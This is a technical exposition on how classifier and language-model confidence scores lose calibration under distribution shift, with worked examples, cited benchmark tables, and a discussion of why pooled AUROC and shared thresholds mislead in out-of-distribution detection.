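Under covariate shift, the probability a(x) that the classifier is correct on input x is the same in both domains. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that the accuracy at every score then carries over if and only if, for each score, the average of a(x) over inputs with that score is the same in both domains.

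The condition is weaker than requiring the two domains to have the same inputs. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the input is a single number X, centered on −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The classifier gives the first of two classes a probability of 1 − 0.25X², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|X|. Inputs at −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5 for both, so the score is 0.25 too high in both domains. The shift leaves the classifier's calibration as poor as it was in the source.

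A model whose outputs equal the true class probabilities for every input would stay calibrated under any covariate shift. Each input with a score of 0.8 would have an 80% chance of a correct label, so the expected accuracy on any mix of such inputs would also be 80%. Ordinary calibration requires only that confidence match accuracy on average over one dataset. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers every question with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero. If the questions that trigger this mistake rose from 20% to 40% of the total, its accuracy would fall to 60% while its confidence stayed at 0.8.

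Dey and colleagues split the Brier score into parts that separate these two properties. One part is noise, the average of a(x)(1 − a(x)), which no score can remove. Another is the variance of a(x) among inputs with the same score, which the score hides. The last is the squared gap between the score and the accuracy. For the photos with a score of 0.8, the parts are:

| | Noise | Hidden variance | Squared gap | Brier score |
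|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wood | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Darker wood | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Changing the score from 0.8 to 0.7 in the darker wood removes only the 0.01. The hidden variance remains. It made the score vulnerable to the move, because if it had been zero, no change in the mix of these photos could have altered the accuracy. A test on source data that checks only the average accuracy at each score doesn't measure this variance.

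### When the classes become more or less common

Label shift changes the correct probabilities themselves. Suppose a classifier of foxes and deer learned from equal numbers of each, and gives a photo a probability of 0.8 for fox. If foxes make up only 10% of the animals in a new wood, the same photo is weaker evidence of a fox. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

P_target(y | x) = r_y · P_source(y | x) / Σ r_k · P_source(k | x), where r_y = P_target(y) / P_source(y) and the sum runs over all classes k.

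The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for foxes and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for deer. The new probability of a fox is therefore

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2) = 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31.

The more likely label is now "deer", with a probability of 0.69. Without the correction, the classifier would predict "fox" with a confidence of 0.8 and be right 31% of the time.

Full calibration on the source, meaning calibration of the whole list of probabilities, is enough for this correction, even if the classifier doesn't give the true probabilities for every input. This is because the inputs within each class keep the same distribution under label shift, so the classifier's outputs for each class do too. Top-class calibration isn't enough, because the formula also uses the probabilities of the other classes.

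The formula also needs the new class frequencies. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) describes black-box shift estimation (BBSE), which infers them from unlabeled target data. BBSE solves the equation Cw = μ, where C contains the share of source inputs with each combination of predicted and true class, μ contains the share of target inputs predicted as each class, and w contains the unknown ratios r. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of deer and 10% of other animals as deer, and in the new wood it labels 45% of all photos as deer. If d is the share of photos there that show deer, then 0.8d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.45, so d is 50%.

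The estimate is reliable only if each class looks the same in the new data as in the training data. Suppose 10% of the animals are deer, and the classifier labels 80% of them correctly, but a new camera makes it label 40% of the other animals "deer" too. It then labels 0.08 + 0.36 = 44% of photos "deer", and the method estimates that 49% are deer. Because the classifier was trained on equal numbers of foxes and deer, the correction would change almost nothing, even though the classifier predicts "deer" more than four times as often as deer appear. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports a similar failure on tissue images from an unfamiliar scanner, where such estimators followed the classifier's distorted rate of positive predictions and amplified it. Sharma and Tapadiva tested BBSE on blood-cell images in 18 combinations of new equipment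 and class frequencies, and in all 18 it lowered macro-F1, a measure of label accuracy that weights all classes equally.

### When new classes appear

A classifier mislabels every input from a class it was not trained on, so any confidence in those labels is too high. In practice, these inputs arrive mixed with familiar ones. Suppose a classifier has no badger class, and a quarter of the photos with a score of 0.8 show badgers. If the score is calibrated on the other photos, 80% of those are labelled correctly, so the overall accuracy at that score is 0.75 × 80% = 60%.

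If a classifier was not trained on badgers, the accuracy it loses at a given confidence score depends on the share of badgers among photos with that score, not among all photos. If it usually gives badgers low confidence, its high scores can stay fairly accurate. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this on DNA sequences, with classifiers trained on 10 classes of bacteria and test data that also included 60 unknown classes. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 0.9 confidence.

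### The 2019 benchmark

That test was part of a larger comparison of how reliable confidence remains under shift. For images, Ovadia and colleagues distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, giving 80 settings in which the correct labels stay the same. They compared methods including the plain MSP, temperature scaling fitted on undistorted photos, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of one network switched off.

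The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distorted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

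Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted photos, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion grew. It still beat the plain MSP on both datasets. Ensembles did best under distortion. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong distortion than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

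Temperature scaling made predicted probabilities less accurate in one test by Ovadia and colleagues. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, using 37 million examples from the company Criteo. To simulate categories that come and go over time, they replaced some of the categorical features with random values. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. This can happen when a model is slightly underconfident on its original data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises confidence, but confidence should fall when a shift lowers accuracy.

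In the click test, ensembles made better predictions but did not narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their median Brier score, 0.366, was the best, but their median ECE was 10.0%, no better than the plain model's.

### Newer image classifiers

The 2019 networks became overconfident as their accuracy fell. Hekler and colleagues found that newer networks, which tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photos, often became better calibrated under distribution shift. Some became slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

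Some networks can avoid overconfidence on a new domain even if their confidence doesn't fall with their accuracy, because they are underconfident to begin with. ConvNeXt's accuracy of 86.2% and ECE of 9.4% on ordinary photos imply an average confidence of about 77%. If its confidence stayed there, its accuracy could fall by about nine points before it became overconfident on average. Calibrating such a network on ordinary photos would raise its confidence and remove this margin.

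*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on data from the original source. The results come from 420 models trained on eight tasks with natural shifts, including X-rays from other hospitals, mammograms from other scanners and animal photos from new locations.

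For a single network, one of the most reliable methods tested was to add texture photos to the data used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. This helped even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures. The likely reason is that none of the classifier's labels is correct for a texture, so these photos raise the fitted temperature and lower confidence in general. This correction doesn't depend on what the target images look like, so it helps only to the extent that the domain shift makes the network overconfident.

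For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration under shift worse. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results by calibrating each network on ordinary data before averaging their predictions. They also found that networks pretrained on large image collections were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and that ensembles of pretrained networks did best overall.

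A training method that helps on familiar data can still do harm under shift. Kalampalikis and colleagues developed one in which the last layer of the network learns more slowly than the rest. These are its Brier scores, in the multi-class version, on clean photos and on photos with added corruption:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
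| Ordinary training | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Slower last layer | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

On CIFAR-10, the method did slightly better than ordinary training on clean photos but clearly worse on corrupted ones. Its lower accuracy on the corrupted photos, 68.8% against 74.3% for ordinary training, explains part of the difference. On CIFAR-100, the method did better than ordinary training on both clean and corrupted photos.

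### New laboratories, hospitals and weather

Sharma and Tapadiva studied a change of laboratory. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 frozen, pretrained image networks to sort white blood cells into five types. They used training images from one collection and test images from three others with different equipment and preparation, including one made with a smartphone and a microscope.

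The average ECE was 0.4% on held-out images from the original collection and 34.8% on the other three collections, where nearly all of the error was overconfidence. Fitting a temperature on the original images lowered the ECE on the other collections only to 31.5%. The classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated on the original images, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and had little effect. Fitting the temperature on all the labeled target images reduced the ECE to 7.0%, so a good temperature existed, but it could not be determined from the original images.

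Temperature scaling failed in much the same way on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers built on models pretrained on satellite images and reports an ECE of 40.0% under cloud, and 40.3% after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Replacing the last layer with one based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

Results for tissue images were more favorable. *PRISM* (2026) tested transfer between the hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection, which all define the labels the same way. A temperature fitted at the source hospital made the ECE at the target hospital worse in only 16% of cases, compared with 61% for other pairs of datasets in the benchmark, where the meaning of the labels was not held fixed. The average ECE also varied about twice as much with the choice of target hospital as with the choice of source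 hospital, so good calibration at one target hospital is weak evidence of good calibration at another.

### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Language models can state a confidence in words, and the same definition of calibration applies. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to do this on math problems. The model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training compares the first with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether that answer is correct.

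They then tested the second confidence on other kinds of question. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, GPQA of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA of short factual questions that the model mostly gets wrong. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the last column is for the same model trained only to answer correctly.

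| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE without confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, as in training | 78.0% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 21.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 31.7% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% | 60.9% |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 78.9% |

Confidence training lowered the ECE on every set of questions, but the ECE remained higher outside math. Calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence also changed in different ways. On TriviaQA the ECE was about three times as high as on math, while the AUROC was the same. On GPQA the ECE was only slightly higher than on TriviaQA, but confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A model with 30 billion parameters did better on GPQA, with an ECE of 2.5%, and worse on SimpleQA, with 39.9%.

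Two versions of a model can be about equally well calibrated on familiar questions while one is clearly worse on others. Finlay and colleagues trained another version of the smaller model with the two training targets swapped, so that the confidence after answering had to match the average success on the problem. On the familiar math questions, its ECE was 2.4%, slightly better than the original's 2.8%. On the other question sets, its ECE was clearly worse than the original's, at 12.8% on TriviaQA, 12.3% on GPQA and 52.9% on SimpleQA.

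Token probabilities, which come from a softmax, have a similar problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning models on math questions in languages other than those used for calibration. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14% for token probabilities and 8% for the paper's method. A variant of the method that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when applied to a different set of math problems.

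### Reweighting the source data

If the owner of the camera has labeled photos from the old wood and unlabeled ones from the new wood, importance weighting can estimate the new accuracy. It gives each source input the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

Inputs that are more common in the target count for more. For any quantity ℓ(x, y), such as the loss used to fit a temperature, the weighted average over the source equals the ordinary average over the target:

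average over source of w(x) · ℓ(x, y) = average over target of ℓ(x, y).

Among the 300 source photos with a score of 0.8, easy ones get a weight of 0.5 because they are half as common in the darker wood, and hard ones get a weight of 2 because they are twice as common there. The weighted number of correct predictions is 0.5 × 180 + 2 × 60 = 210 out of a total weight of 300. This gives the correct accuracy of 70% without any labels from the darker wood.

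The equation assumes covariate shift, under which a given input has the same label probabilities in both woods. It also requires overlap, meaning every kind of input in the target must be possible in the source. If the first camera never worked at night and the new one does, reweighting the daytime photos cannot make up for the missing night photos.

Even where the domains overlap, inputs that are rare in the source can make the estimate unreliable. A few photos may get very large weights, and the estimate then depends on whether the classifier labeled those few correctly. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 200 for the 300 photos above. If dusk photos made up 1% of 1,000 source photos and 99% of the target, ten photos would have a weight of 99 each, and the effective sample size would be about 10.

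The weights are also hard to estimate for images, because the probability distribution of photos is unknown. One common approach is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, the weight is d/(1 − d), where d is the predicted probability that the input comes from the target. If this classifier separates the domains perfectly, the source photos get weights near zero and provide almost no information about the target domain. Importance weighting therefore works best for shifts that change the mix of familiar kinds of input.

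### Using predicted accuracy on target inputs

Since calibration carries over whenever the average of a(x) at each score stays the same, matching the full distributions of inputs is more than a user needs. Dong and colleagues built a training method on this. They add a second output to the network that estimates how likely the predicted label is to be correct, and train it on labeled source data. They then sort source and target inputs into groups by confidence and add a penalty, the expectation consistency loss:

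L = Σ v_j · |A_source,j − A_target,j|, with the sum over all confidence groups j.

Here A is the average estimated accuracy in group j, and v_j is the share of target inputs in that group. In the darker wood, photos with a score of 0.8 have an average estimated accuracy of 0.7, compared with 0.8 in the first wood, so the penalty is positive. The network can reduce the penalty by giving dusk photos lower confidence than daytime ones. Once photos with the same score have similar accuracies, a change in the mix of dusk and daytime photos affects calibration less.

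They tested the method on three collections of digits: the handwritten MNIST and USPS, and the house numbers of SVHN. Each served in turn as the unlabeled target, with the other two as the source. These are the ECEs for a small network, LeNet-5:

| Method | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling on the source | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
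| TransCal (importance weighting) | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| PseudoCal (artificial target data) | 9.1% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| Calibration with target labels | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Importance weighting hardly helped, perhaps because handwriting and street photos overlap so little. The expectation consistency loss did much better, but on SVHN its ECE was still over 20%, compared with 1.0% when the target labels were available.

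The remaining error is unsurprising because the method assumes covariate shift and needs useful estimates of accuracy on target inputs from a network that has seen only source labels. If those estimates were exactly right for every input, the user could report them as the confidence.

Dey and colleagues show that a weaker requirement is enough to correct an existing score. Their method trains a probe, a separate predictor of correctness, on labeled source answers from a language model. It then runs the probe on unlabeled target prompts and fits an increasing function from the original confidence to the probe's predictions. In the camera example, a probe that predicts 90% accuracy in daylight and 60% at dusk would average 0.7 over the new photos with a score of 0.8, so the function would replace 0.8 with 0.7.

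The probe may be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel out at each confidence score. In a simulation with three equally inaccurate probes, the two whose errors canceled out gave almost perfect corrections. The third was always 0.08 too high, and adding more unlabeled data did not remove that error.

With 500 labeled source prompts and 500 unlabeled target prompts, this method lowered the average Brier score by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a correction fitted on source labels. These results cover two language models and shifts in difficulty, task and subject. In another test, on harder math problems, the method improved one model's overall score but worsened its score on prealgebra questions, and it showed no clear gain for the other model. A user can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred without target labels.

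### Labeling a small target sample

Labels from the target make most of these assumptions unnecessary. Sharma and Tapadiva fitted a temperature on a few labeled blood-cell images from each new collection and measured the ECE on the rest:

| Labeled target images | ECE |
|---|---|
| None, no temperature | 35.1% |
| None, temperature from the source | 30.8% |
| 4 | 16.5% |
| 8 | 12.4% |
| 16 | 10.0% |
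| 32 | 8.8% |
| 64 | 8.1% |
| All | 7.4% |

Four labels roughly halved the ECE, and 32 gave most of the improvement possible with a single temperature. This few were enough because the method estimates only one number and the initial error was very large. A classifier that is only slightly miscalibrated would need more labels to improve.

They also tried a correction without labels. The main measurable difference between the collections was in the networks' average feature values, so they adjusted the target features to remove it. Because real blood samples contain mostly one cell type, which dominates a simple average, they first averaged the features within each predicted cell type and then gave the types equal weight. Together with the source temperature, this lowered the ECE from 34.8% to 25.4%, a smaller improvement than four labels gave.

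The labeled images must be a random sample of the images the classifier will be used on. If a technician labels only the clearest cells, the temperature will be fitted to easy images, and the classifier will be overconfident on the rest. The sample also goes out of date when the equipment or the patients change.

A new temperature doesn't correct any of the classifier's predicted labels. None of the 15 networks had a macro-F1 above 0.45 on the smartphone images, so calibrated confidence on them would often be low. Temperature scaling also can't handle a cell type that isn't among the classifier's classes, because the loss used to fit the temperature uses the probability of the correct class, which the classifier doesn't output for such a cell.

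## Why one score means different things on different datasets

Fitting a temperature on labeled photos from one wood settles what a confidence of 0.8 means in that wood. Someone with cameras in several woods may also want to compare scores between them, and "comparable" can then mean three things:

- Same order: correctly labeled photos outrank wrongly labeled ones equally often in every wood, so the AUROC is the same.
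- Same chance of being right: a photo with a score of 0.9 is as likely to have a correct label in one wood as in another.
- Same error rate at one threshold: a single cut-off wrongly flags the same share of correctly labeled photos everywhere.

For two woods A and B, the claims about the chance of being right and the error rate are

P_A(correct | score = s) = P_B(correct | score = s), for every s,

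P_A(score < t | correct) = P_B(score < t | correct), for one threshold t.

Four invented woods, each with 1,000 photos, show how the claims differ. In Oak Wood, 500 photos score 0.9, of which 450 are labeled correctly, and 500 score 0.6, of which 300 are labeled correctly. Pine Wood has the same photos and labels, but every score is 0.3 lower. In Beech Wood, photos with each score are labeled correctly as often as in Oak Wood, but only 100 score 0.9 and 900 score 0.6. In Birch Wood, 400 photos score 0.9, of which 300 are labeled correctly, and 600 score 0.6, of which 200 are labeled correctly.

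| | AUROC | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.6 | False alarms at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Wood | 70% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Pine Wood | 70% | no photos | 90% | 100% |
| Beech Wood | 56% | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Birch Wood | 70% | 75% | 33% | 40% |

Pine Wood and Oak Wood share only the order of their scores. Beech Wood and Oak Wood share only the chance that a label with a given score is right. Most correct labels in Beech Wood have low scores, so the threshold flags far more of them than in Oak Wood. Birch Wood has the same order and false alarm rate as Oak Wood, but labels with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time in one and 33% in the other.

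A model's scores sometimes still rank its likely errors well on a new dataset, even when its accuracy falls. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports on a model that marks blood vessels in images of the retina. On two datasets it had not trained on, the overlap between its markings and the correct ones fell by 6 to 7 points, but the AUROC for finding its errors stayed within 1 to 2 points of the original. The paper concludes that sending uncertain regions to a person remains reliable on unfamiliar data. The AUROC supports this for the ranking of regions, but it does not measure how many regions a fixed threshold would send.

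The claims about order and error rate also apply to detecting OOD inputs, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of right and wrong labels.

### Average confidence in the 2016 tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the average MSP of the OOD inputs beside each AUROC. Some of the pairs:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
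| CIFAR-100 photos | Photos of scenes (SUN) | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos of scenes (SUN) | 95% | 72% |
| News on 40 subjects | News on 12 other subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The MSP separates digits from noise about as well as it separates CIFAR-100 images from scene photos, with AUROCs of 90% and 91%. But the average score is 0.91 for the noise images and 0.56 for the scene photos. A threshold of 0.7 would flag a scene photo with the average score, but on the digit classifier it would accept at least 70% of the noise images. The noise scores average 0.09 below the maximum of 1, and any score under 0.7 is more than 0.3 below it, so at most 0.09/0.3 = 30% of the noise images can score under 0.7.

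The average MSP of wrong predictions on familiar inputs also varied by dataset, from 86% on MNIST to 66% on CIFAR-100 and 53% for the newsgroup classifier. An MSP of 80% is therefore below the average for mistakes on MNIST but well above the average for mistakes on newsgroup posts. The AUROCs for detecting these mistakes, all between 87% and 97%, do not reflect these differences in average MSP.

Average confidence can still be useful when the inputs stay the same and the classifiers vary. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, compared networks on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings and sketches. The rank correlation between a network's average MSP and its accuracy was 0.83, so a user without labels could often pick the better of two networks. This correlation concerns only the order of the networks, and an average MSP is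 still not an estimate of accuracy. Because a network that confidently puts every image in one class would get a high average too, Tu and colleagues proposed a measure that also accounts for how the predictions spread over the classes.

### Number of classes, ambiguous labels and training

The number of classes is one cause of the differences in level. Suppose the top logit is 5 higher than every other logit. With K classes, the MSP is 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻⁵), which is 0.94 for 10 classes, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. The logit gap is the same in each case, but the combined probability of the other classes grows with their number. Trained networks partly offset this by producing larger logit gaps when there are more classes.

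More classes can also make the ranking worse. *MOS* (2021) trained one type of network on parts of ImageNet with different numbers of classes and used the MSP to detect OOD images. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

Similar classes lower the MSP by splitting the probability between them, even when the network recognizes the photo equally well. For example, a classifier might give a photo a probability of 0.9 for "deer". If its owner replaces that class with "red deer" and "roe deer", and the photo could show either, it may now get 0.45 for each. A threshold of 0.8 would then flag a photo it used to accept. The maximum logit avoids this split, but a value of 12 from one network need not mean the same as 12 from another.

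The training objective matters as well. Suppose that for a certain kind of question one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%. Ordinary training on labeled examples has its lowest loss when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning instead rewards right answers. A model that gives the better answer with probability p is right a share

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

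of the time, which is highest at p = 1. The reward therefore pushes the probability toward 100%, although the answer is still wrong 30% of the time. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give an argument of this kind for why language models become overconfident after reinforcement learning. They took a model called Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on labeled examples. Its average ECE over seven tasks fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 80.6% to 87.9%. The extra training used examples from the same seven tasks, so the result says little about an eighth.

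A single model can have similar AUROCs but very different calibration on two datasets. Xie and colleagues asked Gemma-3 12B whether its own answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The AUROC was 80.1% on grade-school math problems and 81.4% on trivia questions, but the ECE rose from 4.5% on the math problems to 23.1% on the trivia questions.

Fitting a separate temperature on each dataset also changes the scale of the scores. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a paper on detecting coughs in sound recordings, reports fitted temperatures of 8.57 on Coswara and 3.62 on ESC-50. In a two-class model, a gap of 10 between the logits would give a confidence of 0.76 at the first temperature and 0.94 at the second.

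### Answer length in language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a softmax probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the short answer and flag the long one, although every token in both had the same probability.

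The usual remedy is to average over the tokens instead of multiplying. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several scores from Llama 3.1 8B varied with output length on translation, summarization and math problems. Sequence probability indicated less confidence in longer outputs, as expected, but two scores that average over tokens indicated more confidence in them.

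For translation, both trends are misleading, because the length of a translation mostly reflects the length of the original and has little to do with its quality. Vashurin and colleagues remove the trend by fitting a line that predicts the uncertainty u from the length of the output y, and keeping only the difference:

corrected uncertainty = u(y) − (α · length + β).

Suppose a translation's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of its sequence probability, typically 0.4 per word. A 10-word translation then typically has an uncertainty of 4, and a 30-word translation 12. If the actual values are 5 and 10, the short translation looks more certain. Correcting for length by subtracting the typical values gives 1 and −2, so the long translation is more certain for its length.

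On other tasks, length does reflect quality. Harder math problems need longer solutions, which contain more mistakes, while longer summaries tend to be slightly better. For these tasks, the method also fits a line from length to quality on labeled examples and adds that trend back to the score. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on three collections of math problems, dividing the model's log-probability by length made it worse at detecting wrong reasoning, and that answer length alone was a competitive detector. The right correction for length therefore depends on the task, and there is no reason to expect a cut-off that suits translations to suit math problems.

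*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* warns that raw sequence probabilities are not comparable across inputs or tasks, and rescales them within each dataset. It caps the scores of the most uncertain 2% of answers, then stretches the range so that the least certain answer gets 0 and the most certain gets 1. Each rescaled score therefore depends on the other answers in the dataset, even though it looks like a probability. On yes/no questions, the average rescaled confidence was 59% and accuracy was 79%. On trivia questions, confidence was higher, at 65%, but accuracy was lower, at 61%.

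### Perfect on each dataset, 75% together

A detector can work perfectly on each dataset separately and still fail when one threshold is used for all of them, because score levels differ between datasets. Suppose a classifier gives every familiar input in set A a score of 0.95 and every foreign one 0.85. In set B, familiar inputs score 0.70 and foreign ones 0.50. The AUROC is 100% on each set, because every familiar input scores higher than every foreign one. But any threshold that accepts the familiar inputs in B also accepts the foreign inputs in A.

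A user who takes inputs from both sets and has a single threshold gets the following:

| Threshold | A: false alarms | A: foreign inputs accepted | B: false alarms | B: foreign inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.90 is ideal for set A but flags every input in set B as out-of-distribution, while 0.60 is ideal for set B but accepts every input in set A. A compromise of 0.80 fails on both sets. Most OOD benchmarks report a separate AUROC for each set, and here both would be perfect.

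Suppose the inputs from A and B are pooled, with both sets equally large and each half foreign. A random pair of one familiar and one foreign input then has four equally likely combinations of source dataset. In three of them, the familiar input scores higher. In the fourth, the familiar input comes from B and scores 0.70, while the foreign input comes from A and scores 0.85, so the pooled AUROC is 75%.

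Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, state the general rule. For familiar inputs from group i and foreign inputs from group j, let AUROC_ij be the chance that the familiar input scores higher. Then

pooled AUROC = Σ w_ij · AUROC_ij, with the sum over all pairs of groups,

where w_ij is the share of familiar inputs that come from group i times the share of foreign inputs that come from group j. The AUROCs for single datasets are the terms with i = j. They leave out every comparison between datasets, and those comparisons are the ones that matter for a shared threshold.

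Because of these weights, the pooled AUROC also depends on what share of the familiar and foreign inputs comes from each dataset. If 90% of the familiar inputs come from B and 90% of the foreign ones from A, the badly ordered pairs have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the pooled AUROC is 19%.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a useless score gives every input from A 0.9 and every input from B 0.6, whether the input is familiar or not. The AUROC is 50% on each set. If 90% of the familiar inputs come from A and 90% of the foreign ones from B, the pooled AUROC is 90%, because the score separates the two datasets. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives the same effect for cancer detection, where the AUROC on combined X-ray collections can exceed the AUROC on each collection. A pooled AUROC is therefore evidence about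 shared thresholds only if the mix of inputs resembles the mix in use.

The loss from pooling can grow with the number of datasets. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that is perfect on each of K equally large groups and has a pooled AUROC of

1/2 + 1/(2K),

which is 75% for two groups, 62.5% for four and 55% for ten.

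They also examined whether the mix of tasks can change which of two scores looks better. Using 11,019 saved answers from a language model on four question-answering tasks, they compared 35 uncertainty scores in all 595 pairs. On the half of the data set aside for confirmation, one score in 239 of the pairs beat the other on every task. In 66 of these 239 pairs, the losing score had the higher pooled AUROC for some mix of the same four tasks. For example, sequence probability beat a score based on agreement between sampled answers by at least 1.4 points on each task, but was 7.9 points behind it on one mix.

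Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted each score so that its values had the same distribution in every task, and none of the 66 reversals remained, so differences in score level between tasks had caused them. The number of reversals is less certain, because many depended on how strict the grading was. Of 62 reversals found on the first half of the data, only 13 also appeared on the second half under all three grading rules.

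The results were more reassuring for image classifiers. The same researchers used the MSP, energy and two other logit-based scores to find a ResNet-50's mistakes on corrupted ImageNet photos, which they grouped by noise, blur, weather and digital damage. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score won on all four kinds of damage, and it still led on the confirmation photos however the four kinds were mixed. When the researchers treated each of the 15 individual corruptions as a group, they found 14 such winners, one of which lost its lead in some mix, and left three cases undecided. All four scores are computed from the same logits, which may be why their levels moved together.

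### Measures that depend on the threshold

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks treat each OOD dataset as a separate task and often give each its own threshold, although a deployed detector has only one. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted under three ways of choosing the threshold.

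| Threshold | ODIN, TinyImageNet | ODIN, SVHN | SNGP, TinyImageNet | SNGP, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on each OOD dataset so that both error rates are equal | 4.7% | 18.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Set on CIFAR-10 for 5% false alarms | 4.3% | 50.9% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Set on CIFAR-100 so that both error rates are equal | 0.5% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

ODIN accepts 18.5% of house-number images when its threshold is chosen for them, but half when the threshold is one a user could set from familiar photos alone. The threshold from CIFAR-100 looks better in the table but wrongly flags 19.6% of familiar photos with ODIN and 16.2% with SNGP. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold without using the test datasets, then reporting both error rates for every test dataset at that threshold.

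They also propose a summary measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for stranger inputs, such as 1 minus the MSP. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve plots the false-alarm rate and another the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm curve + area under the acceptance curve) / 2.

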